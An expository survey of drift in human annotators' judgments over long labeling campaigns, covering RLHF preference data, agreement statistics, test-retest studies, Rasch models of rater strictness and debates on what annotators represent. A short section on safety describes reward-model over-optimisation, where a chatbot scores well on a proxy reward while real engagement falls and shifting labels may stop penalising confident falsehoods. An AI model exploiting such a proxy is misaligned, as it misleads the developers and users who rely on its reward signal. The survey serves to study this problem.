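# Drift in Human Annotators' Judgments over Long Labeling Campaigns

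## How human judgments are collected and what it means for them to drift

Annotator drift is a systematic change over time in the judgment a person would give to the same item under the same instructions. Psychologists and examiners have studied it for decades, because their data come from people who watch, code or grade. Companies that build chatbots now have the same problem, because they pay people to compare and rate what the chatbots write, and use those judgments to train and test the next version. These annotators (or raters) often work on a single labeling campaign for weeks or months. If an annotator would have accepted an answer in March but would reject it in June, the labels from those two months measure different things, even though they are stored in the same column.

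### From a comparison to a trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple, early version of the labeling task at the AI company Anthropic. A worker types a message to a chatbot, sees two possible responses and picks the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continues, with another choice at the next turn. Records of which output a person judged better are called preference data. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. At one stage roughly twenty people produced about 80% of the data, so a few of them changing their minds could affect most of the dataset.

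In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model, annotators also marked how much better the chosen output was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Some projects have annotators rate one output at a time from 1 to 5, but developers usually train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in fourteen batches.

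Nobody can put a person behind every training step, so engineers fit a reward model to the preference data, a model that predicts which output people would prefer. It assigns each output a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links those numbers to choices. For a prompt x and two outputs a and b,

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

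If two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is one point higher has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has about an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. Engineers fit the model by making the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

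The chatbot then responds to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the chatbot toward responses that score higher. To discourage strange outputs that happen to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from its starting point (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ). Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and they rarely stop after one round. Annotators compare the improved chatbot's outputs, and their choices are used to train the next reward model. Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week for five weeks.

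Developers collect labels repeatedly because a reward model is accurate only on outputs that resemble its training data. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a line of social chatbots that Meta took through 15 versions. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in the September batch, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches, where guessing would get 50%. Nie and colleagues report distinct preference patterns in each batch, which could reflect new outputs or changes in the annotators. A later model trained on data from all four batches did well on all of them (73.5% to 75.4%), which they take as a sign that labels from different months do not conflict. This is only weak evidence against a large drift, because the batches held different conversations and a model can fit two standards at once if each applies to a different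 kind of item.

### A definition and four look-alikes

For a fixed item x (in preference data, a prompt and two particular outputs) and fixed instructions, an annotator has some probability of giving each possible label on date t. Drift means that these probabilities change with t. The definition uses probabilities because people are not perfectly consistent. An annotator who would choose output A seven times in ten in both March and June is inconsistent but has not drifted.

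Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, express the same idea in the Bradley-Terry formula by replacing r(x, a) with r(x, a, t). Standard RLHF methods omit the time variable t. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), for instance, the chatbot is indexed by batch and changes each round, but the "preference oracle" that represents the human judges has no time index. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) replaces the human labelers with a large, fixed reward model. These simplifications are reasonable for studying other problems, but they assume that human judgments don't drift.

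Son and colleagues note that a real change in preferences shows up as label noise if it isn't modeled. Suppose that annotators prefer the shorter answer in every comparison of a certain kind until May, and the longer one from then on. If there are equal numbers of comparisons before and after the change, the best-fitting reward gap is zero, which implies a tie even though annotators always had a preference. Son and colleagues tested their method on simulated drift, for example by switching from one reward model to another halfway, so their experiments can indicate how much damage drift would do but not how much drift there is. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, simply states that preferences "drift during and after labeling", as one of several reasons to doubt that a single number can represent what people want.

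Psychologists ran into the problem when they hired people to code behavior. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to code videotapes of mothers and children until they matched a standard coding at least 70% of the time, then moved them on to new tape without feedback. Agreement with the standard dropped at once, by 16% on average, and then stayed roughly level, so this "observer drift", as the field calls it, was sudden rather than gradual. It is less clear whether it was drift in the strict sense, since every session used a new stretch of tape and observers did worse on the more complex stretches (a correlation of −0.52). In educational testing, *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* distinguishes these two possibilities as rater drift, a change in the people who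 grade, and item drift, a change in the questions' characteristics, for instance after too many candidates have seen them.

A chart of average ratings does not separate them. Imagine a project in which annotators rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5, and the monthly average slides from 3.9 in March to 3.4 in June. Drift would explain it: the same people, if they saw the March answers again, would now mark them half a point lower. But so would any of these:

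- The mix of items changed. Easy prompts average 4.2 and hard ones 3.2, and the share of easy ones went from 70% to 20%.
- The pool of annotators changed. Half of them left, and their replacements rate a full point lower.
- The guidelines changed. A new rule allows at most a 3 for any answer with an unsupported claim, and a quarter of the answers used to get a 5 in spite of one.
- The model changed. The company switched to a cheaper version, and half of its answers are one point worse.

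In all four cases each annotator would still rate a given March answer, under the March rules, exactly as before. (Strictly speaking, a new model is also a change in the items, since its outputs are what people judge. It deserves its own line because in RLHF it happens in every round.)

Prompts, guidelines and annotators all change during real labeling campaigns. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta made the prompts more complex over six rounds of work on Llama 3 as the model improved. Nie and colleagues adjusted their annotation guidelines after one version of their chatbot used too many emojis. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined for the third round and found stigma in 66.7% of the items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two who had stayed, and exact agreement fell from .62 to .39. The average share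 of positive labels in that round was about 40% with the new annotator and about 27% without, a difference that could arise even if nobody changed their mind.

Agreement between annotators can fall over a campaign merely because the chatbot has improved, since choosing between two good outputs is harder than choosing between a good one and a bad one. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 predicted 80.7% of annotators' choices when they had called one output significantly better, and 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Annotators also agreed less with one another on close pairs.

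Several causes often act at once. Bai and colleagues found smaller gaps between some of their models' scores than in an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a different setting for generating text, but added that the workforce might have changed, or that the workers might have come to expect more after talking mostly to better chatbots for a while. Only the change in expectations would be drift, and comparing two sets of scores cannot isolate it.

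### Agreement with others and with oneself

Labeling projects usually judge the quality of their data by inter-annotator agreement, that is, how far different people give the same item the same label. The plain percentage flatters, because people also agree by luck. If two annotators each accept 90% of the answers, they would agree on 82% of them without reading a word (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement beyond that level:

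κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If these two annotators agree on 90% of the answers, κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa works for larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and ordered scales. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites a convention that values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are excellent.

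These thresholds should be interpreted carefully because kappa depends on how unevenly the labels are distributed. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for which three people checked proposed labels, 98.1% of the verdicts fell into one category. The agreement expected by chance is then about 96%, so a few disagreements can push kappa toward zero while raw agreement stays above 90%. Kappa may therefore fall as one label slowly becomes rare during a campaign, even if the annotators are as careful as before. Changing the guidelines can also change the coefficients. During the training phase of *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a project on arguments with unstated premises, alpha among three annotators rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three sets of texts as the organizers narrowed the guidelines and required annotators to write out the premises, though practice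 may also have helped.

Intra-annotator agreement compares a person's labels with the same person's labels from another date. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), for example, annotators labeled one set of texts before the main campaign and again after it. This is the comparison that matters for drift, because two annotators can change in the same way and still agree with each other. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 answers in March and in June. In March both accept the same 60, and in June both accept the same 50 of those 60. They agree perfectly on each date (κ = 1), but both now reject ten answers they accepted in March. Comparing each person's June labels with their own March labels gives 90% agreement and a κ of 0.80, which is excellent by the usual convention even though all ten changes are in the same direction.

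Annotators' judgments are likely to drift in the same direction because they read the same guidelines and see outputs from the same model. Annotators may also follow whoever checks them. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), observers who knew that an assessor was checking them agreed more with that assessor than with another whose identity they did not know, which means that they had shifted their criteria toward the assessor they knew about. Taplin and Reid's observers also matched the standard better in sessions with an announced check than in the sessions before and after. Agreement measured during a check that annotators can recognize is therefore a poor guide to how they judge the rest of the time.

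Unannounced repeats avoid this, but a small number of them provides little evidence about drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label passages from research papers, with "annoying" as one of at least three possible labels. One annotator gave that label to 5.6% of the recent items in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, labeled on a different day, which suggests drift. The same annotator also labeled 80 passages twice without being told they were repeats, and gave 67 of them the same label both times. Of the other 13, two changed to "annoying", none changed from it, and 11 moved between other labels. The two changes to "annoying" could reflect either drift or chance.

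### Why a moving judge matters for safety

The safety concern starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure used as a proxy for a goal tends to stop tracking that goal once people optimize the measure. A reward model is such a proxy. Nie and colleagues, whose goal was user engagement, saw this happen with version 12 of their chatbot. On user traffic, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but in a live test the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Bai and colleagues had proposed a repeated loop to address this kind of failure. When the chatbot reaches outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, developers collect new human choices on those outputs and fit the model again. This remedy assumes that the annotators' standard stays the same. If it has changed, the new reward model will shift the chatbot's behavior in the same direction,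 even while the model accurately predicts the latest choices and annotators agree with one another. For example, if annotators have gradually stopped noticing confident falsehoods, the next reward model will learn not to penalize them, and more labels from the same annotators will only reinforce the error. The problem would be worse if the chatbot's own outputs helped change the annotators' standard.

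## Random inconsistency, drift and a considered change of mind

To show that annotators have drifted, researchers need to know how often they would have contradicted themselves anyway, and for most datasets nobody has measured this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of language technology papers, which holds more than 80,000, and found only 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement. Most of those that gave the time between repeated labels had repeated the items within one session, when annotators may still remember their first answer.

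### How often people contradict themselves

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked bilingual speakers of German and English to label 96 short texts as hateful or not, then to label them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check gave the same label 74.5% of the time (κ = 0.49). Half of the repeats appeared in the other language, but this did not make people less consistent. Individual rates ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Choosing between two labels at random would match about half of the old answers, so an annotator who changed 80% of them had probably either mixed up the two options or moved most of the texts from one label to the other, though the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

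*Consistency is Key* extended the exercise to four tasks, with 16 annotators, 50 items per task and a two-week gap. People repeated their labels 74.4% of the time when they judged offensiveness, 69.2% for sentiment, 72.6% for whether one sentence follows from another, and 80.5% for whether an expression refers to something. The average was 74.2%, so roughly one answer in four changed. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so answers would probably change less often on an ordinary mix. They found no clear difference between the two social tasks and the two linguistic ones, which many people think of as objective, although they had expected one.

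Comparisons of chatbot responses seem to be no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to their own past questions, one written with access to stored personal information and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". Switching to "about the same" counted as a change, so some of the 24 changes may not have been full reversals. With so few people, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Still, the researchers thought the weak preferences too unreliable to use and fitted their reward model only to the strong ones.

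These percentages sound worse than the behavior behind them. If an annotator picks the favored label with probability p each time, and the two occasions are independent, then

agreement with oneself = p² + (1 − p)².

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, the figure for the chatbot comparisons. The 74.5% in the hate-speech experiment corresponds to a p of 0.85, and the 58.6% for slight preferences to about 0.71. These calculations treat all items as equally hard, whereas real data mix items with nearly certain answers and items that are close to 50-50. So an annotator whose lean on each item stays the same, and who follows it 85% of the time, will still change about one answer in four.

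Annotators are more consistent when they rate an item again soon after the first rating. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight annotators rate the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three of the pairs again in the same round, at least 12 items later and with the order of the two responses swapped. Across the 24 repeats, annotators gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No rating changed by more than one point, and the average changes were 0.33, 0.25 and 0.21 points, respectively. Similarity may be easier to rate consistently than preference, and some annotators may have recognized the pairs.

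*Consistency is Key* reviews two earlier experiments that found consistency falls as the gap between labelings grows, one over gaps of minutes to days and the other over gaps of a week to a month. The hate-speech experiment found no further decline between two and eight weeks, but it had few data points. Either drift or fading memory would produce a decline over time.

Survey researchers separate these two explanations by interviewing people three times. If errors are random, the correlation between two interviews is the reliability of the question multiplied by the stability of people's real attitudes. One correlation cannot separate the two factors, but three can, on the assumption that reliability stays constant and that each change is independent of the one before:

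reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Correlations of 0.72 between neighboring interviews and 0.648 between the first and third, for instance, imply a reliability of 0.80 and a stability of 0.90 per interval. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares published estimates of this kind with people's answers, given two weeks apart, to 131 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. For 108 of the questions, the two-week correlation was higher than the published reliability. That makes much real change within two weeks unlikely, and suggests that some people remembered their earlier answers or that the online format affected the results. The method has a serious gap for annotation, though, because the correlations stay the same if every annotator becomes half a point stricter.

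### Counting which way the labels change

A shared shift does affect the direction of the changes. Suppose an annotator accepts a certain answer with probability 0.7 in both March and June. The chance of accepting it in March and rejecting it in June is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance of the reverse is the same. This equality holds for any probability, so random inconsistency flips labels equally often in both directions, even across a mixture of easy and hard items. If the annotator has become stricter by June and now accepts the answer with probability 0.5, the chance of a change from accept to reject rises to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the chance of a change from reject to accept falls to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

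Here are two invented annotators who each judge the same 100 answers in March and again in June.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both times | 47 | 40 |
| Rejected both times | 28 | 35 |
| Accepted, then rejected | 13 | 20 |
| Rejected, then accepted | 12 | 5 |
| Total accepted in March | 60 | 60 |
| Total accepted in June | 59 | 45 |

Both annotators agree with themselves 75% of the time, so this percentage alone doesn't distinguish them. Annotator 1's changes nearly cancel out, but Annotator 2 changed 20 answers from accepted to rejected and only 5 the other way. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this imbalance. It ignores the unchanged answers and calculates the probability that 25 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 5, in either direction, which is about 0.004.

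The test needs at least six changes to give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, even if all of them go the same way. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* applied it to both of its annotators. One moved three passages into "annoying" and four out of it, the most even split possible with seven changes. The other made only two relevant changes, both into "annoying", and two changes cannot give a p-value below 0.5. At the rates of inconsistency above, a few dozen repeats per annotator would reveal a large drift but miss a moderate one.

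In *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification*, five raters graded a set of infrared scans twice. Of 390 repeated grades, 325 stayed the same, 49 fell by one grade and 16 rose by one. If falls and rises were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries, although this calculation slightly overstates the evidence because the raters graded the same scans. One rater accounted for 21 of the falls and 5 of the rises, but the other four together also had more falls than rises, 28 to 11. Nobody can say why, because the raters kept no record of the regions they measured or the temperatures they read. They may have become more lenient or measured different patches of skin.

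An imbalance between the two directions of change can also be too small to matter. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training course scored tumor samples on two days, giving 4,441 repeated assessments. At the lower of two cutoffs, 107 results went from positive to negative and 73 went the other way. That is more uneven than one would expect from chance, but the net change is only 34 assessments, or less than 1%. For a labeling project, the useful measure is the net change as a share of all repeats, with the p-value as a check on whether chance could explain it.

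Repeats have to be a random sample of the earlier items. If a project rechecks only the answers that annotators accepted, every change can only be a rejection, and an annotator whose standard has not changed will appear to have become stricter. Rechecking only the highest-rated outputs has a milder version of the same effect, because some of them were rated too high by chance the first time.

In preference data, a shift "toward A" means nothing when the software shuffles which output appears as A. The direction has to come from a property of the outputs, such as length. Researchers can count how many choices moved from the shorter response to the longer one and how many moved the other way. If they check only for shifts between left and right, the changes will look balanced and they will miss a drift toward longer responses.

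An annotator's labels can also change in a pattern without leading to a new standard. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times per myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly stable (κ between 0.47 and 0.73) but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had designed the labeling scheme. In two of the myths, the readings followed much the same sequence of functions, but one reading began a function a step earlier or later than another about twice as often as chance would predict. Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern, so it needs confirming with other readers. If the pattern is confirmed, the inconsistency is far from random but still isn't evidence of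 drift, since an expert can confuse neighboring categories in both directions indefinitely.

### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Saying that an annotator has drifted assumes that the annotator had a standard to begin with. Political scientists have doubted this about survey answers since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months apart, answered almost at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that part of the data used for RLHF has the same defect. They place annotations on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers that people give only because the task demands one. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are ones that people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay stable over time and across wordings. A separate category, measurement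 artifacts, covers cases in which the task went wrong, for instance because the annotator misunderstood it.

Researchers searched PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot responses, for cases where one person had rated an identical response more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated the exchange of "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer can be read as balanced or as evasive.

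These cases illustrate the categories but don't show how common each one is, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose them for their inconsistency. Their wider count covered 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated in PRISM, and the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 pairs (about 20%). The classification depends on the researchers' view of which content could support a preference. For example, they would classify a change in ratings as a non-attitude even if the annotator had grown tired of cheerful greetings.

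Their most quoted figure comes from PluriHarms, a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Here inconsistency is measured across similar prompts with different wording, not across dates. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average, and when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. In this dataset, inconsistent labels pulled the average toward leniency instead of canceling out, as many engineers assume careless or wavering labels do in a large sample.

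Ghafouri and colleagues call this inconsistency "directionally biased", but they are comparing one group of annotators with another rather than measuring drift, and the annotators need not have changed. Part of the link may come from the scale. Someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so strict raters may look consistent for that reason alone. The 18.6% of verdicts that flipped don't show that the original ones were wrong, since removing lenient annotators makes any panel stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

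The finding matters for detecting drift because a growing share of inconsistent annotators would lower the average harm rating, just as other changes in the pool can shift it. Arbitrary labels also dilute real drift. If 30% of the answers are arbitrary and the acceptance rate among the rest drops by 20 points, the overall rate will drop by only 14 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and content of the prompt. They also found no demographic, ideological or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well enough to screen for it in advance.

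### Moral choices over two weeks

Few people have a settled policy on who should receive a kidney, but they will usually try to be fair when asked to choose between two patients, so the task tests whether serious moral judgments stay the same over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran up to five sessions with each participant over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between two hypothetical patients who differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past drinking. The same six choices appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

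On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Someone who does so 15% of the time will contradict themselves in about 25% of pairs of answers to the same choice (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), so the result is in line with the hate-speech experiment. Participants were less stable when a choice involved more trade-offs, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to decide.

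Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). One group of 147 people gave stable answers and had stable models, and over the sessions they relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. Another group of 153 had unstable answers and unstable models, and the weight they gave to each feature kept changing.

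Unstable answers also make a person harder for an AI system to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on 80% of each individual's choices and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 unstable participants than for the 147 stable ones. A language model trained on everybody's choices together showed a smaller gap, of 5 points, but did worse for all groups. Noise alone could explain these gaps, because random choices are unpredictable. Constant noise is a less likely explanation for the results of a separate test, in which the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. Among the unstable participants, errors grew as more choices separated the test from the training data. The growth was clear for models trained on sessions one, three and four, and marginal for session two. If participants had applied a fixed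 standard with a fixed amount of noise, the error rate would have stayed flat. Growing carelessness could also make errors rise, however, so rising error is weaker evidence of drift than an excess of changes in one direction.

Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data why people changed. Participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out, after a hundred or more choices, what they really thought mattered. A designer would want to ignore the first kind of change and adopt the second, but cannot tell them apart from the choices alone.

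### When is a changed judgment an error?

Whether a change in annotators' judgments is an error depends on what the annotators are supposed to provide, which developers seldom spell out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' preferences to cases they have no time to judge themselves. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes and values. Or they may have some authority, as a representative group whose decisions the designers have reason to follow even when they disagree with them. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

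Suppose that in March a group of annotators preferred medical answers that gave one firm recommendation, but by June the same people prefer answers that set out the uncertainties. Their judgments changed mostly in one direction, so this is drift by the definition used here.

If the annotators are an extension of the designers, which labels to keep depends on what the designers want, not on the annotators' own reasons. If the designers still want firm recommendations, the June labels are faulty, and Coyne sees no reason they shouldn't overrule the annotators. If the designers have come to agree with the annotators, the March labels are the ones to discard.

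If the annotators' labels are used as evidence about facts, the designers' preferences are irrelevant. The annotators may have learned over the months to spot overconfident claims, which would make their June labels better than their earlier ones. They may also have started to rely on a cautious tone instead of checking the content, which would make the labels worse. Only a comparison with the medical facts can show whether the labels improved. If the labels are used as evidence about what the public wants, they have to be compared with the public's opinions. A fresh sample of people who have never done the job would show whether opinion in general has changed or only the opinion of those who spent three months reading chatbot answers.

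On the authority view, the June preference is the group's new decision, and designers who correct it back to the March standard are overriding the people they agreed to follow. But Coyne bases the group's authority on its being representative, and long exposure to the task could make annotators unlike the population they came from, even if nobody joins or leaves. Random inconsistency is also a problem for this view, because it is hard to see why a verdict should bind anyone if the same person would have reversed it on another day. Voting reduces this inconsistency somewhat. In the hate-speech experiment, 88.4% of majority labels stayed the same, compared with 74.5% of individual labels.

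The choice of model affects how a project should check its annotators. According to Coyne, a test against the designers' own labels suits the extension model but not projects where annotators represent a community or hold authority. If the test's labels date from March, every considered change of mind since then will count as a mistake, and a project that dismisses people for failing the test will keep those who did not change. The extension model also has a problem with thresholds. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers, who wrote openly that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Two people with the same leanings, each following them 85% of the time, would agree on only 74.5% of items. On material as hard as the hate-speech texts, that threshold could exclude many applicants who share the researchers'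 standard perfectly, though InstructGPT's items may well have been easier.

Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate qualities and deciding what role annotators have in judging each. The designers' preferences can reasonably settle tone, but accuracy about drug doses depends on evidence, offensiveness depends on a community's standards, and decisions about politically controversial answers call for some democratic authority. A single overall preference mixes all of these. If annotators have grown tired of exclamation marks and have also become better at catching wrong doses, the designers might want to correct the first change and keep the second. With only one overall comparison per pair, they cannot tell which change a given label reflects.

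Knowing the annotators' reasons would help. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons alongside choices, and suggest showing people where their answers to the same question conflict. An annotator who sees both answers may call one a mistake, or defend the new one with an argument that the designers can assess. Some will not know why they changed their answer, which is useful to learn before training a model on either one.

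## Changes in strictness and changes in criteria

An annotator who accepts 60 of 100 answers in March and only 45 of the same answers in June may have become stricter, expecting more from every answer. The annotator may instead have changed their criteria weights, meaning how much each property of an output counts, for example by starting to care about length or caution. Both changes can produce the same acceptance rate, but they affect a reward model very differently. Most of the evidence comes from examinations, where a few people grade thousands of essays and a candidate's grade should not depend on who graded it or when.

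### How examiners model strictness

Examiners' standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. It treats a score as the result of several influences that add up. In the form given in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, the odds that a rater gives score k rather than the score just below it are

ln [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − β − γ − d(k)

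- θ is the candidate's ability, or the quality of whatever the rater is judging.
- β is the difficulty of the task.
- γ is the rater's severity, called strictness here.
- d(k) is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k, which is large if raters seldom give that score.

Suppose that θ − β − d(4) equals 1 for some essay. A rater deciding between a 3 and a 4 will give the 4 about 73% of the time if their severity is 0, 62% if it is 0.5, and 50% if it is 1. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits nearly the same formula to people's ratings of summaries, but replaces task difficulty with a term for the aspect of quality being judged. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) also uses a model of this family to separate the quality of AI outputs from the raters' strictness.

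The formula contains only the difference θ − γ, so a strict rater cannot be distinguished from a weak essay unless several raters grade some of the same essays. The same ambiguity arises over time if every batch contains only new items. Examiners usually connect two sittings of a test through raters and tasks common to both. A standard method reuses each common rater's severity from the first sitting in the second, which works only if those raters have not drifted. If they have all become stricter, the candidates will appear to have got worse.

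Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gave each rater a separate severity for each day and tied it to the value from the day before:

severity on day t = severity on day t − 1 + a random step

The steps average zero, and their standard deviation, which differs between raters, measures how much each person drifts. Earlier models estimated each day's severity independently, which makes the estimates erratic when a rater grades few essays a day. In simulations with two raters per essay, linking the days reduced the typical error in estimated severity from 0.40 to 0.28. But the analyst has to assume beforehand how large the steps are likely to be. When each essay had only two or three raters, the model underestimated real drift if the assumed steps were very small, and made steady raters appear to drift if they were large.

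Uto then had ten raters grade the same 134 student essays on a five-point scale over four days, about a quarter of them each day. Each rater received the essays in a different random order, so an essay that one rater graded on the first day might reach another on the last. This makes it possible to detect even a change that all ten shared. Uto also recruited five people to grade in deliberately biased ways, three of them by changing their strictness from day to day. The model recovered the patterns they had been assigned. Some of the estimates are below, where higher numbers mean stricter grading. The averages in the last row are calculated from Uto's figures for the ten ordinary raters.

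| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 11, asked to become stricter | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Rater 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| Rater 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rater 9 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| Average of the ten ordinary raters | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.31 |

Most of the ten raters barely changed in strictness. Rater 6 became more lenient by 0.39, which is enough to affect grades. Uto's version of the formula multiplies these differences by 1.7, so if this rater was evenly split between a 3 and a 4 for an essay on day 1, they would choose the 4 in 66% of cases on day 4. The raters differed from one another by much more than this, with the strictest and most lenient 1.38 apart on day 1. Some became stricter and others more lenient, and the average hardly moved.

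This model cannot represent a change in criteria. It assumes that each essay has a single quality and that raters differ only in their strictness and their use of the scale. If a rater begins to reward length, long essays will score higher than the model predicts and short ones lower, but the rater's estimated severity may not change. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds a term for each rater's bias toward each candidate, which could pick up such a pattern. It also lets discrimination, meaning how sharply the scores separate good performances from weak ones, change gradually over the grading sequence. A tired rater might lose discrimination without becoming stricter.

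### How much trained raters drift

The largest of these datasets comes from school tests that about 1.7 million students in 11 American states and territories took in 2017. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) analyzed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to gold items. These are student responses that experts had already scored and that the software mixed in unmarked. On a scale from 0 to 2, the raters were off by 0.16 points on average. This error changed by less than 0.001 points per day, and the estimate is compatible with no change.

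Palermo also split the variation in error by source. The student responses accounted for 22%, the largest share with an identified source, because some responses are harder to score than others. The test questions and the raters accounted for about 3% each, and the teams for less than 1%. The remaining 71% had no identified source and included cases where a particular rater misjudged a particular response. The model fitted much better when each rater could have a separate time trend, so individual raters did become more or less accurate over time, but they did not all change in the same way.

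These results are reassuring about accuracy but are weaker evidence about strictness, because Palermo measured the size of each error and ignored its direction. A rater who scores one response in five a point too high in the first week, and one in five a point too low in the third, has an average error of 0.2 in both weeks. Supervisors also used the gold items to decide whose work to audit and gave raters feedback, so drift might be larger in a project without such checks.

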